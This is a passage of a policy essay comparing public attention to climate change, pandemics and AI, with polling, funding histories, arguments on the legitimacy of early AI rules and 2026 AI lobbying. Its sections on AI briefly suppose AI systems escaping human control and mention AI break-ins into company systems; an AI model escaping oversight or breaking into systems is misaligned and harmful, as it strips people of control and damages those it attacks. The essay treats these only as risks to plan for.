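Politicians had the largest effect on public concern about climate change. Statements by Democrats in Congress raised concern, and Republican votes against climate bills lowered it. The economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also had large effects. Concern was higher when there was more media coverage, but politicians and the economy largely determined the amount of coverage, and its effect faded quickly. Scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

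Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, trace the changes in public concern. Concern grew in 2006 after the release of Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which produced extensive news coverage. It started to fall in late 2007, after Republicans had begun questioning how serious the problem was, and dropped sharply in 2008 as the economy collapsed. It rose briefly in 2009, when House Democrats pushed for a climate law, and fell again once Republicans campaigned against the Senate's version.

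The model explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in concern, according to the paper as quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013). That is less impressive than it sounds, because the index has only 36 quarterly readings and the researchers list at least eighteen measures that might explain them. If all eighteen went into one regression, random numbers in their place would explain about half of the variation on average (18/35).

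Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Republicans may have found it safer to vote against climate bills because polls showed that voters had become less worried. The finding on weather may not hold for later years either. Gallup reports that solid majorities of Americans noticed an unusually warm winter in 2012, 2016 and 2017, and that each time the share who worried a great deal was at least five points higher than the year before. But that is only three winters, and in 2017 people could also have been alarmed by a new president who dismissed climate change and had just taken office.

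Even with these weaknesses, the study gives reason to doubt that public concern will rise as evidence accumulates. Climate science grew stronger throughout those nine years, but concern ended close to where it started.

### Organised opposition and the party split

Environmental protection once had support from both parties. In 1970 the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act without a single vote against, and only one member of the House declined to support them. In 1990 the House passed another set by 401 to 25. One co-sponsor was Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who in 2015, as a senator, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, argues that support had always been broad but shallow, and that once the public's attention moved on, politicians had less reason to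 follow the public and went back to what their own factions wanted. If so, the end of Downs's cycle also makes it easier for parties to move apart.

Organised opposition grew during the 1990s, when conservatives fought the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions. They attacked its cost and the science behind it. By 2013 the average Democrat in Congress scored more than 70 points higher than the average Republican on the 100-point voting scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group.

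Voters followed, moving further apart by party. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans told Gallup that rising temperatures were due more to human pollution than to natural changes. In March 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 percent. The share among all adults must have been around 60 percent in 2001 and was 64 percent in 2026. Twenty-five years of further evidence barely changed the average because the parties moved in opposite directions. Only 6 percent of Republicans now worry a great deal about global warming, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded.

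Researchers disagree about why Republicans' views changed. Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster note in *The great divide* (2017) that a number of studies attribute this to systematic efforts to spread doubt through the media. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, puts more weight on who gave the warnings. It argues that Republicans were put off because they heard about the danger overwhelmingly from politicians they opposed.

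*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) supports that view. It compared climate scepticism in nearly 200 polls with the content of news coverage. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. An experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online gives better evidence of cause than the polls do, though such volunteers don't represent the country. The two explanations are compatible, since an organised campaign could have given Republicans arguments for rejecting a message they already disliked because of who was delivering it.

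The split seems to come more from what conservatives heard about climate change than from a general distrust of science. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which scientists agree and many conservatives don't. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution.

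### The Inflation Reduction Act

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, which set aside roughly $370 billion for energy and climate, much of it as tax credits. Every Republican voted against it, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a tie in the Senate. Public attention had not surged before the law passed, since at most 4 percent of Americans had named the environment as the top problem the previous autumn. In the month it passed, 37 percent named an economic problem, and the bill's sponsors had named it after inflation.

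Public concern is therefore a poor guide to when a climate law will pass. It had been about as high in 2007, but the bill that followed failed in the Senate. The difference in 2022 was that Democrats narrowly controlled both chambers and could use a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate.

Republicans used the same procedure in July 2025, when they controlled both chambers and the White House. Their tax law ended the credits for electric cars and home solar panels and cut short those for wind and solar farms, though credits for nuclear power and batteries lasted longer. Climate was no more prominent with the public by then, as no more than 2 percent of Americans named the environment as the country's top problem in the months up to spring 2025 (Gallup (2025)).

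Party control explains the cuts at least as well as public inattention does, though inattention may well have made them easy. Republican lawmakers had opposed the law from the start, and few of their voters were worried about the climate. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change. The gap between the parties has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked in 2018.

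Laws with broader support are not entirely safe either. In February 2026 the Trump administration repealed the "endangerment finding", which had allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. The act is still law, but the government stopped using it to regulate those gases. In a Napolitan News Service (2026) survey of 1,000 registered voters a week later, 12 percent said they were following news about environmental regulations very closely, and 54 percent said not very closely or not at all.

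Climate change stayed in the background for the rest of the year. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) listed AI, prices and the Middle East among the subjects that had pushed climate aside in the election campaign. Just before the midterms, Shah's *The Key Climate Issues to Watch In The Midterm Elections* (2026) said that climate might not be top of mind for most voters. Afterwards, O'Neill's *What Democrats Can Learn About Environmental Voters From the Midterms* (2026) reported that voters did care about the environment and were tired of "small adjustments on the dial".

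### Is AI following the same path?

American opinion on AI is divided by party about as much as opinion on climate was in 2001. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the cause of warming was 20 points then and is 62 points now. The September 2026 polls on AI's pace and risks had gaps of 22 and 24 points. The questions differ, and part of the AI gap may be a reaction to a Republican president, but the gap opened less than four years after ChatGPT's launch.

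Other evidence points to less partisan sorting. Democrats and Republicans largely agree on protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In Punchbowl News's spring 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, 7 percent of Democratic staffers and 5 percent of Republican staffers expected AI and data centers to be among voters' top three issues, so staffers in neither party thought their party had much to gain from the subject.

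The partisan split over AI seems most likely to widen over data centers, because the parties already disagree about the environment. In Gallup's March poll, 46 percent of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, slightly more than the 44 percent who worried as much about climate change. UPI (2026) reports that a majority of Democrats had this level of worry about data centers, compared with no more than 38 percent of Republicans.

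Greater attention to AI could also widen the gap. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people seemed to divide by party only as they learned about an issue and their leaders' positions on it. Many voters don't yet know their leaders' positions on AI. Who delivers the warning therefore matters for insiders who want the public to pay more attention. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a campaign led by prominent Democrats could make Republicans more sceptical than if they had heard nothing.

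Organised opposition to AI regulation already exists. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates and oppose strict regulation. As with fossil fuels, a few companies stand to lose a lot from regulation, while the people it might protect are numerous, scattered and mostly not yet harmed.

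The two industries have different reasons to spread doubt, however. Opponents of the Kyoto Protocol gained if people doubted the forecasts. AI companies raise money on forecasts of rapid progress, so they have little reason to persuade anyone that transformative AI is far away. They have more reason to argue that the dangers are manageable, or that strict rules would cost too much.

### What the climate case can't show

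People who act on climate or AI forecasts have to rely on models of a future they can't observe. But climate forecasts rest on well-understood physics, and AI forecasts have nothing comparable. Refrigerant gases threw off Hansen's forecast because he wrongly predicted what governments would do, not because he misunderstood how gases trap heat. AI experts disagree about the process itself. Climate scientists have disagreed about how fast the planet will warm, but less than Christiano and Erdil disagree about how soon AI could overtake people. Discounting a particular date is therefore more reasonable for AI than it was for climate, and a campaign to spread doubt would have more real disagreement to draw on.

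Climate change has also been slow enough for public opinion to follow it, with a lag. Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found that 68 percent of Americans think global warming is happening and 16 percent think it isn't, so most of the public has come to accept at least that part of Hansen's warning. Americans have been slower to see global warming as a danger to themselves. The share who told Gallup that it would seriously threaten them or their way of life in their lifetime rose from 25 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2026, or about 0.7 points a year. If opinion about AI moved at that pace, it would shift by about three points before 2030, when Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field.

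The speed of AI's effects could also help the public notice them. Nobody could prove in 1988 that a particular drought came from greenhouse gases, and a gradual rise in temperature is easily lost among ordinary hot and cold years. Rapid job losses from AI would show up in monthly employment figures, and the people who lost their jobs would usually know why. They could still be misled, since a company cutting staff for other reasons may find it more flattering to blame AI.

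## Pandemic preparedness: panic and neglect

Pandemics show how people react when a predicted disaster arrives suddenly, which global warming is too gradual to show. They spread in weeks, and experts had warned of one for years before COVID-19. Public health officials have come to expect a pattern they call "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends.

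### Warnings before 2020

In 2005 a strain of bird flu, H5N1, was killing about half the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread between people. That November President George W. Bush published a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. He wanted to watch for outbreaks abroad, stockpile antiviral drugs and build enough factory capacity to make vaccine for every American within six months of a pandemic's start. Congress provided about $6.1 billion by the following summer.

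The next flu pandemic, the swine flu of 2009, was milder than officials had feared. Critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of exaggerating the danger, and journalists found that some of its advisers had ties to companies that sold flu drugs. American officials handed out about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile and never replaced most of them. Federal preparedness grants to states and cities fell from $940 million in fiscal 2002 to $675 million in 2019, a cut of more than a quarter before adjusting for inflation.

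Ebola killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in West Africa, between 2014 and 2016. The WHO declared an international emergency about five months after Guinea reported the outbreak, and several panels reviewed what had gone wrong. A commission organised by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated in 2016 that pandemics would cost the world more than $60 billion a year on average, and recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. By those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it reduced losses by 7.5 percent.

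Governments acted on the cheaper recommendations. The WHO set up an emergencies programme, and in 2017 governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines that companies have little commercial reason to develop. Strengthening laboratories and disease surveillance in poor countries would have cost much more, and mostly went unfunded.

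In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy. More than 50 countries had written national preparedness plans by then, but none had fully funded one. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about three months later. The board was right about the kind of disaster and roughly right about the economic damage, since world output fell by about 3 percent in 2020. The death toll was lower, at about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 by the WHO's estimate. But the board couldn't say when the pandemic would come, so readers in 2019 couldn't tell whether to expect it in 2020 or 2050.

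### How quickly attention came and went

The table shows responses to Gallup's open question alongside the regular budget of the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies. The spring 2021 polling figures come from Gallup (2021), the summer 2021 figures from Gallup's *Coronavirus Ticks Up as Most Important U.S. Problem* (2021), and the 2022 figures from Gallup's *Inflation Dominates Americans' Economic Concerns in March* (2022).

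| Year | Named the coronavirus or disease as the top problem | Stockpile's regular budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13% in March, 45% in April | $705 million |
| 2021 | 25% in March, 20% in April, 8% in June, 12% in July | $705 million |
| 2022 | 20% in January, 13% in February, 3% in March | $845 million |
| 2026 | under 0.5% in autumn | $750 million |

The rise of 32 points in a month took COVID-19 almost to the level terrorism had reached a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when 46 percent named it. Of the problems Gallup had tracked over the previous two decades, only the economy in 2008 scored much higher, at 58 percent. In Britain, 85 percent named the coronavirus as one of the country's biggest issues in an April 2020 Ipsos poll, which let respondents name several.

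The decline was partly a reasonable response to the virus. Mentions reached a low in June 2021, when cases and deaths were low, and rose again as new variants spread. The last drop, from 20 to 3 percent in two months, is harder to interpret. The Omicron wave was receding, but Russia had also invaded Ukraine, and mentions of the war and of inflation each rose by seven points between February and March 2022. Tens of thousands more Americans died of COVID-19 before the end of that year.

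COVID-19 also became a lower priority for the public. In Research!America's *What would you say is the single most important health issue*, the share choosing COVID-19 fell from 51.6 percent in 2021 to 10.8 percent in 2023 and 3.7 percent in 2025. Public concern about AIDS had faded more slowly. Gallup (2020) found that 62 percent of Americans called it the most urgent health problem in 1987, 18 percent in 2000, and no more than 1 percent since 2009. Better treatment explains some of the decline for AIDS, as vaccines do for COVID-19.

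Democrats and Republicans divided over the coronavirus within months. Gallup (2020) reported that mentions rose again in July 2020 almost entirely among Democrats, by 14 points to 38 percent. By April 2021, 27 percent of Democrats and 13 percent of Republicans named it. Americans took two decades to divide as far as they have over the causes of global warming. The faster split over the coronavirus suggests that an AI disaster could become a partisan issue before officials have worked out what happened.

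A visible disaster can therefore close a gap in attention far faster than the slow drift in climate opinion suggests. But the change didn't last, and a lag ends only if attention stays high. People had good reason to stop naming a danger that had eased, and their silence does no harm if somebody goes on preparing for the next disaster.

### Did the money fade too?

Congress responded to the crisis with large one-off sums. In March 2020 it made up to $16 billion available for the stockpile, more than twenty times the regular annual budget. The regular budget hardly changed at the height of public alarm, then rose after most people had stopped paying attention, reaching about $980 million in 2024. It was later cut to $750 million for 2026, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.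 Prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2020, so the 2026 budget buys roughly a sixth less than the budget in place when the pandemic began.

This partly supports Downs, who expected the programmes set up during a surge of interest to outlive it. The more ambitious plans failed. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, tests and other defences, but Congress never passed it. In March 2022, the month mentions of the coronavirus fell to 3 percent, House leaders dropped $15.6 billion of COVID-19 money from a spending bill. This followed a dispute over taking some of the money from funds promised to states, so the timing doesn't prove that public inattention was the cause. A law passed that December created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but in 2025 the Trump administration left it with almost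 no staff.

Politicians have an electoral reason to behave this way. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. The study covered storms and floods, not disease, but a prevented pandemic is at least as hard for voters to notice as a prevented flood.

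### The Pandemic Fund

Two international projects came out of COVID-19, and both were still under way in late 2026. One, the Pandemic Fund, is hosted by the World Bank and gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for laboratories, surveillance and health workers. It was created in November 2022 to "break the cycle of panic and neglect" (Pandemic Fund, 2026).

The Pandemic Fund launched with $1.4 billion in pledges (Devex, *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*). Two years later it sought another $2 billion and had secured $982 million after a pledging event in Brazil (Devex, *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*). By June 2026 the total had reached nearly $3 billion, and the fund had awarded $1.4 billion in grants to 67 projects covering 128 countries. Countries had requested more than six times the available funding (Pandemic Fund,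 *Strengthening Global Health Security*, 2026).

The board also reports better results. Health workers in the countries it supports tracked 31 outbreaks against a target of seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to respond. They met the target in 52 percent of the outbreaks, up from 14 percent in the previous report. The number of outbreaks is small, and some are easier to spot than others.

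The sums are also small. UN member states estimate that the world underspends on preparedness by $15 billion a year. The fund's contributors have pledged an average of about $0.8 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of that. The fund counts a portfolio of $11.5 billion, but $10.1 billion of that comes from other lenders and the countries' own budgets. Some of that $10.1 billion would presumably have gone to health systems anyway, and even the whole portfolio is smaller than one year's shortfall.

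### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member countries vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Countries can't sign it until they have agreed an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and then 60 of them must ratify it. Negotiators missed their original target of May 2026 for the annex. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, they were aiming for May 2027, more than seven years after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

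The annex would set the terms of a trade in which a country that finds a dangerous new pathogen quickly shares samples and genetic data, and in return gets access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their output available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Poorer countries remember 2021, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses.

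*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes what still divided countries in November. The African group insisted that access and benefits are "two inseparable pillars", and proposed that samples and data stay with the country or region that collected them and that manufacturers sign benefit-sharing contracts before getting access. A common objection is that companies have little reason to sign because they can get a virus's genetic sequence anyway, as they did in January 2020. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having lawful, traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return.

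So the delay comes partly from each side having to give up something valuable, as well as from a loss of interest. Downs expected enthusiasm to cool at that point. Some delegates in September saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators in November that they didn't need to design a perfect system for all time.

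Pandemic preparedness still has broad political support, at least formally. On 12 October the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on it by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against (Cullinan (2026), in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). A civil society alliance welcomed the declaration but found few concrete or time-bound commitments in its 64 clauses. Ebola was spreading in Africa at the time, but hardly anyone in the United States named disease in Gallup's polling.

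### American preparedness funding in late 2026

In July 2026 the federal health agencies published their staff's estimate of what preparedness requires, which is $53.3 billion over fiscal 2027 to 2029, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat. Most of the increase would go to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. Its funding would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. CIDRAP quotes Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks the document lacks a cohesive plan. The agencies that would receive the money also have an interest in a high estimate.

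The White House, by contrast, had again asked for deep cuts to the health department, according to *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again* (Faust, 2026), a critical newsletter by a physician. Writing in October, Faust expected Congress to reject the cuts, as it had the year before. Senate appropriators published their health bills in mid-November, about six weeks after the fiscal year began (KFF, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, 2026). Flat funding, well below what the agencies want and well above what the president requested, seems the most likely outcome.

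### What paid off

Some of the research done in the quiet years helped speed up the Covid-19 vaccines. After SARS appeared in 2002 and MERS in 2012, a few laboratories kept studying the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. By 2017 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and their university partners had found that two small changes hold the protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, the company Moderna and its government partners already had the design principle, and they injected their first volunteer on 16 March. American regulators authorised two vaccines that December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

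Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year. A later analysis led by John Ioannidis of Stanford put the number at about 2.5 million over almost four years. Even the lower estimate would justify the earlier research many times over.

Pandemic preparation looks easier in hindsight than it was, because histories rarely cover the preparations that turned out to be useless. Neglect also held back vaccine research. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Texas, had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but couldn't find the money to run them. Emergency funding also mattered during Covid-19, when governments paid to manufacture vaccine doses before anyone knew whether they worked.

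Preparedness plans helped much less than research did. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international scorecard, ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the world, and more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. South Korea had learned from a small disaster, a 2015 MERS outbreak that killed 38 people there. The government changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval, and within weeks of its first COVID-19 case the country was testing thousands of people a day.

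As with pandemics, an AI disaster would probably get the public's attention very quickly, but what governments could do with that attention would depend on the knowledge and people already in place. Preparation that proves useful can still be cut afterwards. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind both of the first authorised COVID-19 vaccines.

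### Climate change, pandemics and AI compared

How far either precedent applies to AI depends on how similar the risks are.

| | Climate change | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Decades | Weeks | Hours to decades, depending on the harm |
| Visible victims | Many, but hard to attribute | Many, and doctors can identify them | Few so far, and often hard to identify |
| Chance to learn from small events | Good but slow | Good | Good for misuse and accidents, doubtful for loss of control |
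| Reversibility | Very low for centuries | Outbreaks end, deaths are permanent | High for many uses, very low for some |
| Expert agreement | High on the cause | High that one will come, none on when | High on present abilities, low on timing and severity |
| Do the warners profit? | Rarely | Some do, such as vaccine makers | Company leaders do, most other experts don't |

Harms from AI can develop at different speeds. An AI agent can break into a company's systems in hours, while office jobs may disappear over ten years. Public attention could therefore follow the pandemic pattern for the first and the climate pattern for the second, and a government that waits for a sudden shock could miss the slower harm.

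People who send money to a caller with a cloned voice usually find out that AI has hurt them. But a graduate who can't find work can't tell whether the cause is AI, a recession, or better applicants. During COVID-19, newspapers could print a daily count of deaths, but no similar count exists for harm from AI.

The AI break-ins of summer 2026 were small but useful events, since they revealed weaknesses while doing fairly little damage. But AI changes faster than a pathogen does, so people may learn little about next year's systems from an incident with this year's. Loss of control is the hardest case, because the behavior of a system too weak to escape human control doesn't show what a system that could escape would try.

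Society has time to wait for public attention only when mistakes can be reversed. A hospital that regrets buying an AI scheduling tool can go back to the old one, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. A lasting loss of control over AI would also be hard to undo.

AI experts mostly agree about what current systems can do but disagree about what comes next. Virologists can't predict when the next pandemic will start either, but they can estimate from past pandemics roughly how often to expect one, and plan around that. AI experts can't make a similar estimate because there has never been a transition to transformative AI.

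AI company leaders have a stake in their forecasts, but that doesn't make the forecasts wrong. In the 2009 flu dispute, some of the WHO's advisers did have ties to drug companies, and the danger of a pandemic was still real. People who dismissed later pandemic warnings because of such ties would have ignored the monitoring board's warning in 2019, even though the board didn't sell vaccines.

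## Can rules be legitimate before the public is paying attention?

Few voters were paying attention when scientists did the coronavirus research that proved useful in 2020, and hardly anyone complained afterwards about not being consulted. AI rules are harder to justify without public attention because they settle who may build a powerful technology, who checks it and who bears the burden of any delay. If Congress writes those rules while about one American in a hundred names technology as a national problem, people who dislike the result could fairly object that they never agreed to it.

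### Three parts of legitimacy

A decision is democratically legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it, even when they wanted a different one. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in the 1990s, distinguished two such reasons. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' influence over a decision through elections, parties and campaigns, while output legitimacy comes from results that serve citizens. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on a fair and open process in which officials work competently, explain themselves and listen to everyone with a stake.

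A rule that AI developers must report serious accidents has input legitimacy if voters elected a party that promised it, and output legitimacy if the reports help prevent later accidents. It has throughput legitimacy if officials published a draft, heard from hospitals and unions as well as AI companies, and gave reasons for the final wording.

Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results. Good procedure can't make up for the lack of either, but secretive or corrupt procedure can discredit both. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, and nobody will know for years whether AI rules written in 2026 worked, since a disaster that a rule prevents leaves no trace. For now people can judge only the procedure, which in Schmidt's account isn't enough to make the rules legitimate.

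### The argument for acting early

The case for regulating before the public is engaged runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may soon cause severe harm that nobody can reverse.
2. If officials wait until most citizens are paying attention, some of the choices will be gone.
3. Elected officials may act for citizens on matters that citizens haven't considered.
4. Therefore officials may regulate AI now, on the strength of expert forecasts.

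Critics of the first premise point out that experts disagree about timing and that the boldest forecasts come from people selling AI. But the premise is qualified by "may", and doubtful forecasts can justify rules that impose small burdens without justifying heavier ones, just as they justified only the less demanding option for Dana, the invented billing clerk.

The second premise assumes that attention will arrive too late. Public attention to the coronavirus surged within a month, and if a serious AI incident had the same effect, officials could wait on many issues. They would still have to act before a dangerous model's weights were published, because nobody can recall them afterward. Early laws can also remove choices: a federal law that overrides state AI laws, for example, stops fifty legislatures from trying other approaches.

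The third premise is old. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his effort. On Burke's view, officials have the authority to decide, but that doesn't make their decision neutral. Slowing AI down is a loss for a patient who is counting on it to find a drug, and that patient may have voted for the official who slowed it.

A narrower conclusion survives these objections. Officials can cite citizens' future freedom to choose as a reason for measures that protect it, such as accident reports, outside testing and the power to halt a model, but not for permanent decisions about how much work to automate or who gets the profits.

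### The argument for waiting

Opponents of early rules can reply with an argument of the same shape:

1. Choices that reshape society need citizens' authorisation.
2. Citizens who haven't attended to a choice haven't authorised it.
3. While citizens aren't attending, the people already in the room have most influence over it.
4. Therefore large early choices lack a mandate and tend to serve those people.

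One objection to the first premise is that legislatures already delegate major decisions to central banks and drug regulators. The comparison is imperfect because voters have had decades to observe those bodies but not AI regulators.

Taken literally, the second premise implies that the criminal law lacks a mandate, since crime ranks as low as technology in Gallup's poll. Nobody concludes that. Voters elect governments to deal with whatever comes up. A more careful premise would be that officials learn little from an election about voters' views on a subject if voters don't know the parties' positions on it. This fairly describes AI, on which many Americans trust neither party.

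The third premise is about who wins when few people are watching, and the evidence on AI lobbying bears on it. But even if the premise is true, the argument has a larger weakness, because it counts just as much against doing nothing. If Congress passes no law, AI companies will keep deciding what to train, when to release it and how much to disclose. For instance, when METR assessed Anthropic's rate of progress, Anthropic chose which evidence to redact. Even the accord that companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. The companies' leaders are unelected, and most Americans distrust them.

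The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that keeping an issue off the agenda is itself a use of power. People who favour waiting for public attention before making rules can answer that a company's decisions are easier to undo than a statute, which stays in force until a new majority repeals it. That is true of prices and product features. They can also argue that customers authorise companies by using their products, but customers can't consent on behalf of people whose jobs those products replace.

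### What an inattentive majority has authorised

Large majorities support rules for AI, but few people consider the subject a high priority. Two ideas from the political scientist V. O. Key's *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) are useful for interpreting this combination.

Latent opinion is the view people would form if an event or a campaign brought a subject to their attention. Politicians try to guess it, because an opponent could raise the subject before the next election. Voters can therefore influence a decision they aren't following.

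The other is a permissive consensus, in which broad but mild approval leaves officials free to act without pressing them to. Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold applied the phrase in 1970 to European integration, which national leaders had advanced for years with vague support from voters. In 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, and French voters approved it with only 51 percent. Many people who had accepted the general idea objected when they saw a particular treaty.

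The 86 percent support for independent safety standards in a Quinnipiac poll looks like a permissive consensus. In Pew findings reported by Communications of the ACM, 58 percent of the American public and 56 percent of AI experts also worried that the United States would not go far enough in regulating AI. An official who writes weak rules therefore runs a greater risk of public opposition, once people pay attention, than one who writes strict rules.

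But most people may support a goal even though no single way of reaching it has majority support. Suppose 86 people in 100 want safety standards. Of those, 36 want a government agency to license the testers, 30 want an industry body to run the tests, and 20 would let AI companies hire testers themselves. No design is the first choice of a majority. Dana may well be among the 86, but no pollster has asked her whether a regulator should need a court order to stop a model. She has authorised officials to start work on the problem, but she would have good reason to object if they told her she had approved the details.

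Fear of latent opinion is also a weak check on some AI decisions. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters can punish a legislator for an outcome only if they notice it and can trace it to a government action the legislator supported. A graduate who can't find work may never connect that to anything the government did. Some important uses of AI are hard to notice. In a survey of 3,513 British adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 61 percent had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18 percent knew AI could help determine who is eligible for welfare benefits. After a lasting loss of control over AI, punishing the legislators responsible would come too late to help.

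### Who gets their way when few people are watching?

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) supports the claim that early rules serve insiders. Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Managers' organisations usually got the rules they wanted. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians had little reason to learn the subject and relied on managers' expertise, often in informal working groups. Journalists tended to defer to managers as well. When an issue becomes prominent, parties compete for votes on it, and lobbying skill and expertise count for less.

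AI is a good test because the public pays much more attention to some parts of it than to others. Data centers get a lot of attention, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The rules for testing advanced models get less, and there the industry has the kind of access that Culpepper described. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that want Congress to override state AI rules. The aides included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The trip doesn't prove that anyone changed a bill, but it gave the companies time with the people drafting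 the rules, which few of the citizens who want AI rules will ever get.

Companies are also spending more on lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) uses federal disclosures to show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so between July and September, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The number of organisations that reported lobbying on data centers doubled in a year (Cama 2026, *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*).

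Lobbying grew as the public became more interested, but this is compatible with Culpepper's argument. Spending measures effort, and companies have to try harder once they can no longer count on politicians to leave an issue to them. Their losses in the ballot measures suggest that the extra effort achieved less.

Culpepper's account also fits AI less well because it works best when businesses agree on what they want, and AI companies don't. POGO notes that some of them favour more oversight, although an AI safety advocate told it that "all of the money" was against regulation. Rival companies have a reason to point out the weaknesses in each other's proposals, which gives politicians information that a united industry would withhold.

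### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI donors took opposing sides of that disagreement in the midterms by funding two rival networks of super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes strict regulation and wants one national rulebook. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Together with smaller groups, they spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

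Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's donations to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors at more than $180 million. The center, which campaigns for limits on election spending, argues that such sums drown out ordinary citizens. If spending had such a direct effect, though, the donors should have gotten better results.

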